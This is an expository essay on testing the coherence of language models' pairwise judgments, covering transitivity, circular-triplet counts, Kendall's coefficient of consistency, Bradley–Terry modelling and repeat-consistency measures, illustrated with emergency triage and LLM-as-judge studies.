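# Transitivity and self-consistency as tests of a language model's pairwise judgments

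## Pairwise judgments and what it means for them to be coherent

A pairwise judgment is an answer to a question of the form "which of these two has more of X?", where X can be size, clarity, urgency or anything else that comes in degrees. Psychologists were collecting such answers from people by the 1920s, and researchers now also collect them from large language models, sometimes by the hundred thousand. The judge is the person or model that picks one of the two items. Its judgments are coherent if a single ordering of the items is compatible with all of them. That ordering need not be correct, so a judge that ranked the world's cities by population in reverse order would still be coherent.

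Hospital emergency staff, for example, sort arriving patients by urgency (triage), and many American hospitals record the result on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the written histories of two adult patients at a time and required it to pick the more acute case. Over 10,000 pairs, it picked the patient whom staff had placed on the more urgent level 89% of the time. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, asked a later model, GPT-5-mini, the same question about children. It agreed with staff on 73% of 114,052 pairs, half of which came from two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale.

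Those percentages measure agreement with an answer key, not whether a model's answers agree with each other. The study of children could not have tested that, because each child appeared in only one pair. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which patient should be seen first in each of the 435 possible pairs of 30 emergency patients. With an answer for every pair, one can check whether the answers put the patients in a single consistent order.

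### Why ask about pairs

There are two obvious alternatives. The judge could score each item separately, or it could sort the whole list at once.

Scores tend to be coarse. In the children's data, staff had put about 74% of patients on just two of the five levels, which leaves many patients in a waiting room tied. Models also tend to cluster their scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, scoring answers from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values and gave two answers identical scores 67% of the time. When asked directly which of two answers was better, with a tie allowed, the model nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered information missing from the scores. In triage, a comparison is also closer to the decision staff have to make. Williams and colleagues point out that which patient gets the last resuscitation bed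 matters more in practice than either patient's exact level.

Sorting a whole list at once is hard for a judge. Pokharel and colleagues note that a model's output changes with the length of the list and the order of its items, which makes rankings of long lists unreliable. Statisticians had a similar concern about human judges long before language models. Bradley (1982) observes in *Paired Comparisons* that people find tastes, smells and sounds easier to assess a few at a time, before their senses tire.

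Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, so 30 patients make 435 pairs and 300 make 44,850. *SCAN* (2025), which presents a method for assessing language models, rejects pairwise comparison for this reason, while accepting that it is usually more reliable than separate scoring. A forced choice can also make nearly equal items look different. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale, and the average gap was 0.19 points. The same model still picked winners when required to, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated.

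Triage is only one use of pairwise judgments, and probably not the most common. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic evaluation of language models, where a judge decides which of two responses is better, and learning from AI feedback, where such decisions help train another model. Search systems use pairwise judgments to rank documents by relevance. Some researchers use them to find out what a model values. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagines a doctor with one free appointment and two patients: a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Doctors disagree about such cases, partly because they weigh urgency, remaining years of life and cost differently. Kohane therefore uses a model's choice to probe the values in its behaviour.

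### From pairs to a ranking

Transitivity requires that if the judge chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. When every pair in a finite set of items is compared and there are no ties, the judge's choices are transitive if and only if exactly one ranking of the items agrees with all of them.

If a judge picks a winner for every pair of patients and its answers are transitive, they fit exactly one ranking. If some patient had beaten the one with the most wins, then by transitivity that patient would also have beaten everyone the top winner beat, and would have even more wins, which is impossible. So the patient with the most wins beat everyone else and goes first in the queue. Repeating the argument for the remaining patients gives the rest of the ranking. Conversely, pairwise answers read off a ranking are always transitive, because "higher on the list" is a transitive relation.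 If the judge skips some pairs, its answers may fit several rankings.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, states that transitivity is necessary for a scale that assigns every item a number consistent with the choices, and that it is also sufficient when the set of items is finite. This form of the result also covers ties. The numbers represent only the order of the items, not how far apart they are.

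Coherence is a demanding standard. Ten patients make 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to answer all 45 two-way questions. Only about 3.6 million of those correspond to a ranking. A judge that tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce a coherent set about once in 9.7 million attempts. A judge that does produce one is almost certainly using some orderly process, but it could be ordering patients by age or by the length of their notes as easily as by urgency.

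### Checking without an answer key

If a judge puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ann, we can see that the judgments conflict without knowing the correct order. This makes coherence an appealing test, especially where no answer key could exist. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote that when people compare things by a quality that no instrument measures, there can be "no objective criterion" of whether each judgment is correct. He concluded that a scale built from such judgments can be validated only by their consistency.

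Pokharel and colleagues faced a present-day case of this when they had models compare households that needed housing in St. Louis, as well as emergency patients. An agency that turns such comparisons into a ranking has no direct way to assess the result, but it can look for cycles in the answers it has already collected. Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents methods for repairing a model's inconsistent answers, but reports finding none that effectively secured both consistency and agreement with reality.

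### What a cycle means

How bad a cycle is depends on what the judge was asked.

Some pairwise questions are about facts, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Populations are numbers, so city A cannot be larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. If a model's answers form such a cycle, at least one answer is false, although the cycle does not show which. The same is true of questions about which of two events came first, or which of two objects is further to the left.

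Questions of quality, such as which of two essays is clearer, are less clear-cut. An essay can have clear sentences and a muddled structure, and a judge may attend to a different aspect in each comparison. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links intransitive judgments about documents to queries that a document can answer in several valid ways. Judgments can be intransitive even when the judge applies the same rule throughout. Tversky describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, or the more experienced one if their IQs differ by three points or less. If the first applicant has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, the second 123 and four years, and the third 126 and two years, then the first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience. But the third beats the first on intelligence, with a six-point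 lead. Each decision is defensible, yet there is no best applicant. Such a cycle shows that the answers do not come from a single scale of quality, but not that any particular answer was a mistake.

When a judgment expresses a preference between outcomes, there may be no fact that could make it false. Critics usually call cyclic preferences irrational instead, and the best-known argument for this is the money pump. Suppose someone owns A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A in exchange for B plus a small fee. The owner welcomes every trade and ends up with A and less money.

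One objection is that a person who knew about all three offers would stop early. Having got C, they would refuse B, because B leads to A minus the fee, and they prefer C to that. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that foresight defeats this version and replies with another, in which the trader first asks for a fee to let the owner keep A for good. If the owner refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse again, to swap A for C. The owner can foresee that they would take C at the last step, so they would take B at the step before. They therefore expect to end up with B if they don't pay the fee. Because they prefer A to B even after a small fee, they pay for something they could have kept for free. This seems to me a strong reply to the foresight objection, but whether rationality always requires transitivity remains an open question. Baumann (2022), in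 *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that it does so only in some cases.

A model that ranks patients has no money to lose, so the money pump applies to it only by analogy, but cyclic answers can still do practical harm. Pokharel and colleagues argue that whoever turns them into a queue has to break the cycles, so a patient's place depends on an arbitrary feature of the method. Triage also shows that one question can belong to more than one category. Narang and colleagues treat urgency as close to a fact and use the staff's levels as the reference, while Kohane treats the choice between two patients as an expression of values with no universal standard.

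### Judges that waver

A person who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions may give different answers, though we have so far treated the answer to each pair as fixed. Thurstone started from this observation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) and inferred that the impression each item makes fluctuates around a typical value. The closer two items' typical values are, the more often their order changes between comparisons. This makes it natural to study the choice probability, the probability that the judge picks A over B, which we can estimate by asking about the same pair repeatedly.

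The Bradley–Terry model is the most widely used simple account of such probabilities in this field. It gives each item one score, *s*, and makes the choice probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Because differences add up, the model makes testable predictions. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, and the judge should pick A over C about 88% of the time. The item with the higher score is always more likely to be picked, so the choice probabilities of a judge that fits the model can't form a cycle, although its individual answers still can by chance.

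Bradley works through a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons. The fitted scores predict that tasters would choose the second version over the first about 83% of the time. They did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. In his experience, the model usually fits data of this kind well, and where it fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack. He credits the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it for chess players in 1929, before Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. The formula gives results very similar to those of Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

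Two tests of coherence grew out of this work. The triplet test looks for cycles among three items. *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* traces it to Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who proposed it in 1940. The repeat test gives the judge the same comparison again and looks for a changed answer. A judge can pass either test and fail the other. Pokharel and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles the items at random on each run and answers every pair according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its answers in one run are unrelated to those in the next. Conversely, a judge could give the same cyclic answers every time.

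In 1969, Tversky combined triplets and repeats by asking the same people to choose between each pair in a triplet many times. He counted an option as preferred only if a person chose it more than half the time. Wavering alone does not explain a cycle among preferences defined this way, and he reported such cycles in students' choices between gambles.

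## Counting circular triplets

The triplet test needs one answer for every pair of items. A set of *n* items has C(n,2) = n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five patients require 10 questions. The same set has C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triplets, which is also 10 for five patients.

The order in which the prompt lists the two items can affect how consistent a model's answers look. Suppose a model always picks whichever item comes first. If the researcher numbers the items and always lists the lower number first, the answers form a perfect ranking, because item 1 beats everything, item 2 beats everything except item 1, and so on. If the researcher randomizes the order for each pair, the same model's answers are random. Pokharel and colleagues randomized the order this way, so this habit would have shown up as incoherence.

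The next step is to draw a dot for each item and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. Mathematicians call the resulting directed graph a tournament, because it resembles the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once. Three items are a circular triplet if the arrows between them form a loop.

Suppose a judge compares five patients and puts Ann before everyone else, Ben before Carla and Dan, Carla before Dan and Eva, Dan before Eva, and Eva before Ben. Two of the ten triplets are circular. Ben comes before Carla, Carla before Eva and Eva before Ben, and the same thing happens with Ben, Dan and Eva. The violation rate, *r*, is therefore 2/10, or 20%.

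Alphabetical order fits nine of the ten answers, and the exception is the judge putting Eva before Ben. That reversal makes two cycles because Carla and Dan stand between Ben and Eva, and each forms a cycle with the reversed pair. In general, one reversed answer in an otherwise perfect ranking makes as many cycles as there are items between the two. Reversing two neighbours makes none, since the answers then fit a ranking with those two swapped. The number of circular triplets is therefore not a count of mistakes. In a ranking of 30 patients, reversing the answer for the top and bottom patients makes 28 cycles, while reversing the answers for 15 separate pairs of neighbours makes none.

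### A shortcut from the number of wins

Checking every triplet is easy with five items, but 30 items have 4,060 triplets and 500 have about 20.7 million. We can instead calculate the number of circular triplets from how many comparisons each item won.

The trick is to count the triplets that are not circular and subtract. If three answers fit an ordering, exactly one of the three items beats both of the others. In a circular triplet each item beats one and loses to one, so no item beats both. An item with *s* wins therefore sits at the top of one coherent triplet for every pair of items it beat, which makes C(s,2) = s(s−1)/2 triplets. Each coherent triplet has only one top item, so adding these numbers up counts none of them twice. The number of circular triplets, *T*, is what remains:

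$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

In the example, Ann has 4 wins, Ben and Carla have 2 each, and Dan and Eva have 1 each. Ann is at the top of 6 coherent triplets, Ben and Carla of 1 each, and Dan and Eva of none. That makes 8, so T = 10 − 8 = 2, as before. Counting losses instead of wins gives the same result, because every coherent triplet also has exactly one item that loses to both of the others.

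The formula gives the number of cycles but not which items form them. Two judges whose answers produce the same win counts have the same *T*, even if they disagree on individual pairs. Finding which patients are in cycles still requires checking the triplets.

### The maximum, and the coefficient of consistency

To judge whether two cycles among five patients is a lot, Kendall and Babington Smith compared the number of cycles with the maximum possible. Kułakowski (2017) proves their formula for that maximum step by step in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*.

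Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the total number of wins is always C(n,2) and only their distribution can vary. *T* is largest when the sum in the shortcut is smallest. Suppose one item has *p* wins and another has *q*, with *p* at least two larger than *q*. Moving a win from the first item to the second lowers the first item's term in the sum by *p* − 1 and raises the second's by *q*, which is smaller. Evening out the wins therefore increases the number of cycles until no two items differ by more than one win.

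With an odd number of items, all of them can have the same number of wins. Picture five patients around a table, each of whom beats the next two clockwise. Everyone has two wins and so is at the top of one coherent triplet, which leaves 10 − 5 = 5 circular ones. The three-item version of this arrangement is rock, paper, scissors. With an even number of items, half of them must have one more win than the other half. Putting these win counts into the shortcut gives

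$$T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), is then

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

ζ equals 1 if all the answers fit a single ranking and 0 if they contain as many circular triplets as possible. For the five patients, *T* is 2 and its maximum is 5, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Because *T* is a whole number, ζ can take only a few values for small sets. It can only be 0 or 1 with three items, and 0, 0.5 or 1 with four.

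### What a coin-flipping judge scores

A ζ of 0.6 is only slightly better than a judge would get by flipping a fair coin for each pair of patients.

The three answers about a triplet can come out in eight ways, all equally likely for a coin-flipper. Two of the eight are circular, one for each direction round the loop, so the expected violation rate is 1/4. The triplets overlap, but averages add up regardless of overlap, so the expected number of circular triplets is C(n,3)/4. Dividing by the maximum and simplifying gives the expected ζ:

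$$E[\zeta] = 1 - \frac{\binom{n}{3}}{4\,T_{\max}} = \begin{cases} 3/(n+1) & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ 3/(n+2) & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

With five items, random answers score 3/6, or 0.5, on average. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 480 contain two or fewer circular triplets, so random answers score 0.6 or better 47% of the time. They get a perfect 1 about 12% of the time.

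A classic data set shows how easily this can mislead. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a help page in R Documentation for the programming language R, reproduces a dog's choices among six foods from Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 article. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. These choices contain 5 circular triplets out of a possible 8, so ζ = 0.375. The example code labels the result "moderate consistency". But flipping a coin for each choice would also produce an average of 5 circular triplets, a quarter of the 20 triplets among six items, so the expected ζ for random choices is also 0.375. Random choices would be at least as consistent as the dog's 51% of the time.

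Most of the dog's cycles come from its choice of apple over meat, because meat beat all the other foods and apple lost to all of them. If it had chosen meat, only one cycle would remain and ζ would be 0.875. With so few items, one odd answer can make a nearly perfect judge indistinguishable from one that chooses at random.

Small sets therefore make a judge look more coherent than it is, so a report of ζ should always include the chance baseline. For example, Pokharel and colleagues write in an appendix that the expected ζ of their simulated judge is 0 when every answer is a coin flip. That is a good approximation for hundreds of items, but their smallest simulation had 20, for which the expected value is 0.14. Their lowest target for ζ in that simulation, 0.1, was therefore below the average for pure guessing.

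One can also formally test whether a judge produces fewer cycles than chance would. The function described in R Documentation uses exact probabilities for small sets and an approximation for larger ones. The approximation may be inaccurate for fewer than eight items. A judge can pass such a test while being only slightly more consistent than a coin-flipper. With 30 items, a coin-flipper's ζ averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. A judge with a ζ of 0.2 is far above that average, yet 22% of its triplets are circular, compared with 25% for the coin-flipper.

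A more informative approach is to rescale ζ so that chance becomes 0 and perfect coherence stays at 1. To do this, subtract the chance value from ζ and divide by one minus the chance value. The size of the set then cancels out entirely:

$$\frac{\zeta - E[\zeta]}{1 - E[\zeta]} = 1 - 4r$$

The five patients score 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2 on this scale, and the dog scores 0. The rescaled figure depends only on *r*, so it adds no information for a reader who knows the violation rate and that guessing gives 25%.

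### Why ζ depends on the number of items

The violation rate is the number of circular triplets divided by the number of all triplets, r = T/C(n,3). (The formal definition in Pokharel and colleagues has C(n,2), the number of pairs, in the denominator. This is a misprint, since they describe *r* as the fraction of all triplets that are circular.) They rewrite ζ in terms of this rate:

$$\zeta = 1 - r \cdot \frac{\binom{n}{3}}{T_{\max}}, \qquad \frac{\binom{n}{3}}{T_{\max}} = \begin{cases} 4(n-2)/(n+1) & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ 4(n-1)/(n+2) & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

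The factor that multiplies *r* depends only on the number of items. It is 1 for three items, 2 for five and 3 for ten, and it approaches 4 as the set grows. So if *r* stays the same, ζ falls toward 1 − 4*r*.

| Items | Largest possible *T* | Average ζ if r = 5% | Average ζ if r = 10% | Average ζ if r = 25% (coin flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
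| 10 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1,120 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 41,650 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| No limit | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A judge with a violation rate of 10% averages a ζ of 0.80 on sets of five items and 0.61 on sets of 100, although its answers are equally coherent in both cases. It is therefore only fair to compare the ζ of two judges if they judged sets of the same size. Otherwise it is better to convert back to *r*. For example, one of the models in the triage experiment had a ζ of about 0.90 on 500 patients, which corresponds to a violation rate of about 2.5%. An average ζ of 0.90 on sets of five would correspond to a rate of 5%.

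Whether *r* stays the same as the set grows depends on the judge and on where the added items come from. Pokharel and colleagues simulate a case in which it falls. They use a Bradley–Terry judge and space the items' scores evenly, so each added item lengthens the scale. A cycle then occurs only if the judge reverses the two items furthest apart in the triplet, or gets that pair right and reverses both of the narrower pairs. Both are very unlikely unless all three items are close together. The number of close triplets grows in proportion to *n*, while the total number of triplets grows in proportion to *n*³. The violation rate therefore shrinks roughly as 1/*n*², and ζ rises toward 1.

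This simulation also shows that ζ can be high even when the judge is close to guessing between neighbouring items. When neighbours differ in score by 0.3, the judge picks the better one only 57% of the time, but it picks the better of two items ten places apart 95% of the time. In a set of 30 items spaced this way, ζ still averages about 0.86, because most triplets contain items that are easy to tell apart.

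With real households and patients, Pokharel and colleagues found that *r* stayed roughly constant as the number of items increased. They concluded that the models' noise does not depend on distance in the way the Bradley–Terry model predicts. I don't think this follows. They drew their smaller sets at random from the items they had already compared. Every triplet is equally likely to end up in a random subset, so on average the subset has the same share of circular triplets as the full set, and *r* would have stayed roughly constant for a Bradley–Terry judge too.

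They also argue that a Bradley–Terry judge would have a ζ close to 1 with hundreds of items, but this is true only if the scale gets longer with every item. Five hundred emergency patients do not span a much wider range of urgency than 30 do, so they are packed more closely together and there are still plenty of close triplets. The result does support using a modest random sample of items to estimate the violation rate for a large set.

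### When the judge answers only some of the pairs

Five hundred patients make 124,750 pairs, and asking a model about all of them can be too expensive. Pokharel and colleagues asked about a random 40%. A triplet is usable only if all three of its pairs are in the sample, which happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. That still leaves about 1.3 million of the 20.7 million triplets.

The estimate of *r* is simply the share of complete triplets that are circular. Multiplying it by the factor for the full number of items and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of ζ:

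$$\hat{r} = \frac{\text{circular complete triplets}}{\text{all complete triplets}}, \qquad \hat{\zeta} = 1 - \hat{r} \times \binom{n}{3} \Big/ T_{\max}$$

The hats mark estimates. Pokharel and colleagues checked the method on their simulated judge with 30 items, keeping between 20% and 100% of the answers. The average estimate stayed close to the true value of 0.859 throughout. Individual estimates varied more with fewer answers, since keeping 20% of the pairs leaves only about 32 complete triplets out of 4,060.

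The shortcut from win counts doesn't work when some pairs are missing. If an item beat two others but the judge was never asked to compare those two, the three items do not form a complete triplet, but the shortcut would count them anyway. A program has to check each complete triplet individually.

The estimate is also unbiased only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. This rules out data from most efficient ranking methods, which use earlier answers to decide which pair to ask about next. Merge sort, for example, sorts short lists and merges them into longer ones, skipping every comparison whose result it can infer by assuming transitivity. Its final ranking therefore agrees with every answer it collected, so those answers contain no cycles, even if the judge answered at random.

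### Cycles of more than three items

A judge could also put A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. A test limited to triplets will still detect this if the judge has compared every pair and there are no ties.

This is because the judge also compared A and C, which are not next to each other in the loop. If it put C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triplet. If it put A over C, then A, C and D do. In any longer loop, the comparison between two items that are two steps apart either closes a cycle of three or shortens the loop by one item, so repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three. A complete set of answers with no circular triplets therefore has no cycles of any length, and fits a single ranking.

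The argument depends on the judge having compared A with C. If it never compared A with C or B with D, its four answers still form a loop, but no triplet is complete, so the triplet test does not detect it. Ties cause a similar problem. If A ties with C and B ties with D, none of the triplets is circular in the strict sense, even though the answers conflict.

Simply counting conflicts that involve ties as violations does not fix ζ either. Kułakowski shows that four items can then have four conflicting triplets, while the formula for the maximum allows only two, so ζ would be −1. This matters because researchers often let models declare a tie, as Pokharel and colleagues did in their prompts.

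### Testing larger subsets

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, use a measure that looks for cycles of any length. They draw random subsets of *K* items and check whether the judge's answers within each subset contain a cycle. The share of subsets without one is the score:

$$s_{\text{tran}}(K) = \frac{\text{number of sampled subsets without a cycle}}{\text{number of sampled subsets}}$$

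They draw at most 1,000 subsets, enough to put the estimate within about three percentage points of the value for all subsets, with 95% confidence. If the judge has answered every pair, s<sub>tran</sub>(3) is one minus the violation rate. If some pairs are missing, a larger *K* can reveal more violations. For example, the loop of A, B, C and D with both diagonals missing passes at *K* = 3 and fails at *K* = 4.

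But missing pairs can also inflate the score, because a subset with few answers has little chance of containing a cycle. Liu and colleagues report an s<sub>tran</sub>(5) of 98.4% for a data set of human choices between summaries. That data set has only about six comparisons per text on average, so its score cannot be compared directly with that of a model that has compared every pair.

Liu and colleagues note that the score typically falls as *K* grows. With a fixed set of answers, it can never rise, apart from sampling error. Removing a random item from a random subset of five leaves a random subset of four. If the five had no cycle, neither do the four, but adding a fifth item to four without a cycle can create one. A subset of five has no cycle only if none of its ten triplets is circular, whereas a subset of three has only one triplet.

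The chance baseline falls much faster. *K* items have K(K−1)/2 pairs and thus 2<sup>K(K−1)/2</sup> possible sets of answers, of which only K!, one for each ordering of the items, fit a ranking. A judge that answers at random therefore passes 75% of the time with three items, 37.5% with four and 11.7% with five. Liu and colleagues give the number of possible sets as 2<sup>K</sup>, which is right for three items but too low for four, where it gives 16 sets even though there are 24 rankings.

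Because the subset size is fixed, scores can be compared between collections of different sizes, but only if *K* is the same. This is the main advantage over ζ. We can't convert s<sub>tran</sub>(5) exactly into a violation rate, but we can put bounds on the rate, because a subset of five that fails has between one and five circular triplets out of ten. If 9% of subsets fail, as they did when Meta's Llama-3-8B judged the coherence of summaries, the violation rate is between 0.9% and 4.5%.

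Liu and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2023 or 2024, on summaries, search results and the order of events in short stories. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning first, s<sub>tran</sub>(5) ranged from 68% to 97%, far above the 11.7% expected from coin flips. Some of this consistency may come from the order in which the prompts listed the items. Their algorithm for building the graph always puts the lower-numbered item first, so a model that always picked the first item would produce a perfectly transitive ranking. Mistral-7B scored 95% on summaries but picked the same summary only 60% of the time when the two were swapped.

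## Asking the same comparison again

A judge's self-consistency is the share of repeats on which it gives the same answer as before. Researchers repeat comparisons in at least four ways, and each can expose a different problem.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What a different answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The identical prompt | Nothing | Randomness in how the model produces answers |
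| The same pair, swapped | Which item comes first | Dependence on position, or randomness |
| The same question, paraphrased | The wording | Dependence on wording, or randomness |
| The whole ranking | Often the selection of pairs and the order of items | Any of the above, or an effect of which pairs the judge saw |

In every row except the first, the model might have changed its answer even if the prompt had stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to repeat the identical prompt as a baseline before they can attribute a changed answer to the order or the wording.

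Studies often mix these procedures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times. It describes the evaluations as identical, but it shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so its results combine randomness with the effect of order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) deliberately combines the two effects in a measure that compares a judge's answers across both orders.

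A paraphrase can also change the instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried two supposedly equivalent prompts on ten pairs and found that the majority answer differed in 5 of 20 cases. But one prompt told the model to think step by step, while the other listed criteria such as correctness and completeness, which may explain some of the difference.

### How often two runs agree

Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability *p*, and each answer is independent of the previous one. Two answers match if both are A, which has probability *p*², or if both are B, which has probability (1 − *p*)²:

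$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A judge with *p* = 0.9 agrees with itself 82% of the time. The lowest possible rate is 50%, at *p* = 0.5, which is equivalent to flipping a coin.

Other measures give different numbers for the same judge. If *p* is 0.9, then 90% of the judge's answers match its more common answer, two runs agree 82% of the time, and three runs all agree 73% of the time. These measures are easy to confuse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a "flip rate", the share of the 50 answers that differ from the most common one, which averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change if rerun, but this is too low because the first answer can also be the less common one. Applying the formula to each of the 29 pairs shows that at least 18% of reruns, or more than one in six, would give a different answer.

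An average also doesn't show how inconsistency is spread across pairs. Two runs would agree on 90% of pairs if *p* were about 0.95 for every pair, but also if the judge had a fixed answer to 80% of pairs and flipped a coin for the rest. GPT-4o-mini was closer to the second case. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 11 of the 29 pairs, while for four others the less common answers made up at least 44% of the total.

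"Self-consistency" is also the name of a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced for improving a model's answers. The model reasons through the same question several times, and its most common final answer is used. This kind of voting makes a judge more stable unless *p* is 0.5, in which case it doesn't help at all. If *p* is 0.9, the majority of three answers is A 97% of the time, and two such votes agree about 95% of the time, compared with 82% for two single answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority of 11 answers matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, but the 15 least stable pairs needed more than 50 answers to reach that level. Voting also only identifies the judge's usual answer, which may be a bad one.

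### Repeating a question at temperature zero

Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature 1 the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the chance of choosing the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always chooses it, which is called deterministic or greedy decoding.

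With deterministic decoding, a model gives the same answer every time it repeats a comparison, so its agreement with itself doesn't show how close the decision was. If it gives "A" a probability of 51% and "B" 49%, it will answer A every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 two of its answers would agree only about half the time.

Low temperatures above zero have nearly the same effect. For a judge that states its verdict immediately, a temperature of *T* raises the odds of A over B to the power 1/*T*. Pokharel and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, a judge that picks A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 98% of the time, and its agreement with itself would rise from 52% to 97%.

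Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests from several people in a batch, whose size affects the order of the additions. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times.

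These differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when the two best options have similar scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can then change which token ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several types of chip and found that it was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 and 1. If a judge states its verdict immediately, a changed answer at temperature 0 is therefore a sign that it was nearly undecided. But if it writes out its reasoning first, a small early difference has more text in which to grow, as *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out.

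In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's answers for one pair still split evenly. The paper suggests that the remaining variation comes from the provider's computing systems. But if these trials also shuffled the order of the responses, a model that always picked the same position would look just as unstable.

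Researchers can't always choose the temperature. *M-GATE* reports that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Repeating the prompt is a more informative test with such models, because the researcher cannot switch off the randomness.

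### Correcting agreement for chance

High agreement can also come from a judge that gives one answer most of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. Even if they choose at random, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. One judge with the same habit would agree with itself equally often across two runs.

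Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed for comparing raters, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if the same answers were distributed at random. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Across repeated runs of one judge, α measures test-retest reliability.

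For a judge that picks its preferred item with probability 0.9 on every pair, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.18. If A and B win equally often overall, *D*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, so α is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64, well below the raw agreement of 82%.

The value of α also depends on how a study counts disagreements. Nominal distance counts all disagreements equally, while ordinal distance counts a change from A to a tie as smaller than a change from A to B. Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal distance when they had three open models compare chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. Over three runs at a temperature of 0.6, α was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

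All three values are well below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. But Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't record how often human judges agree with themselves, so it is unclear how well a human would do on the same task.

### Swapping the two items

Consider again the judge that always picks the first item in the prompt. Its answers never change when the prompt is the same, and always change when the items swap places. So it gets a perfect score on identical repeats and the worst possible score on swaps. (If the researcher records only "first" or "second" as the answer, α is undefined, because there is no variation at all and *D*<sub>e</sub> is zero. The researcher has to record which item won.)

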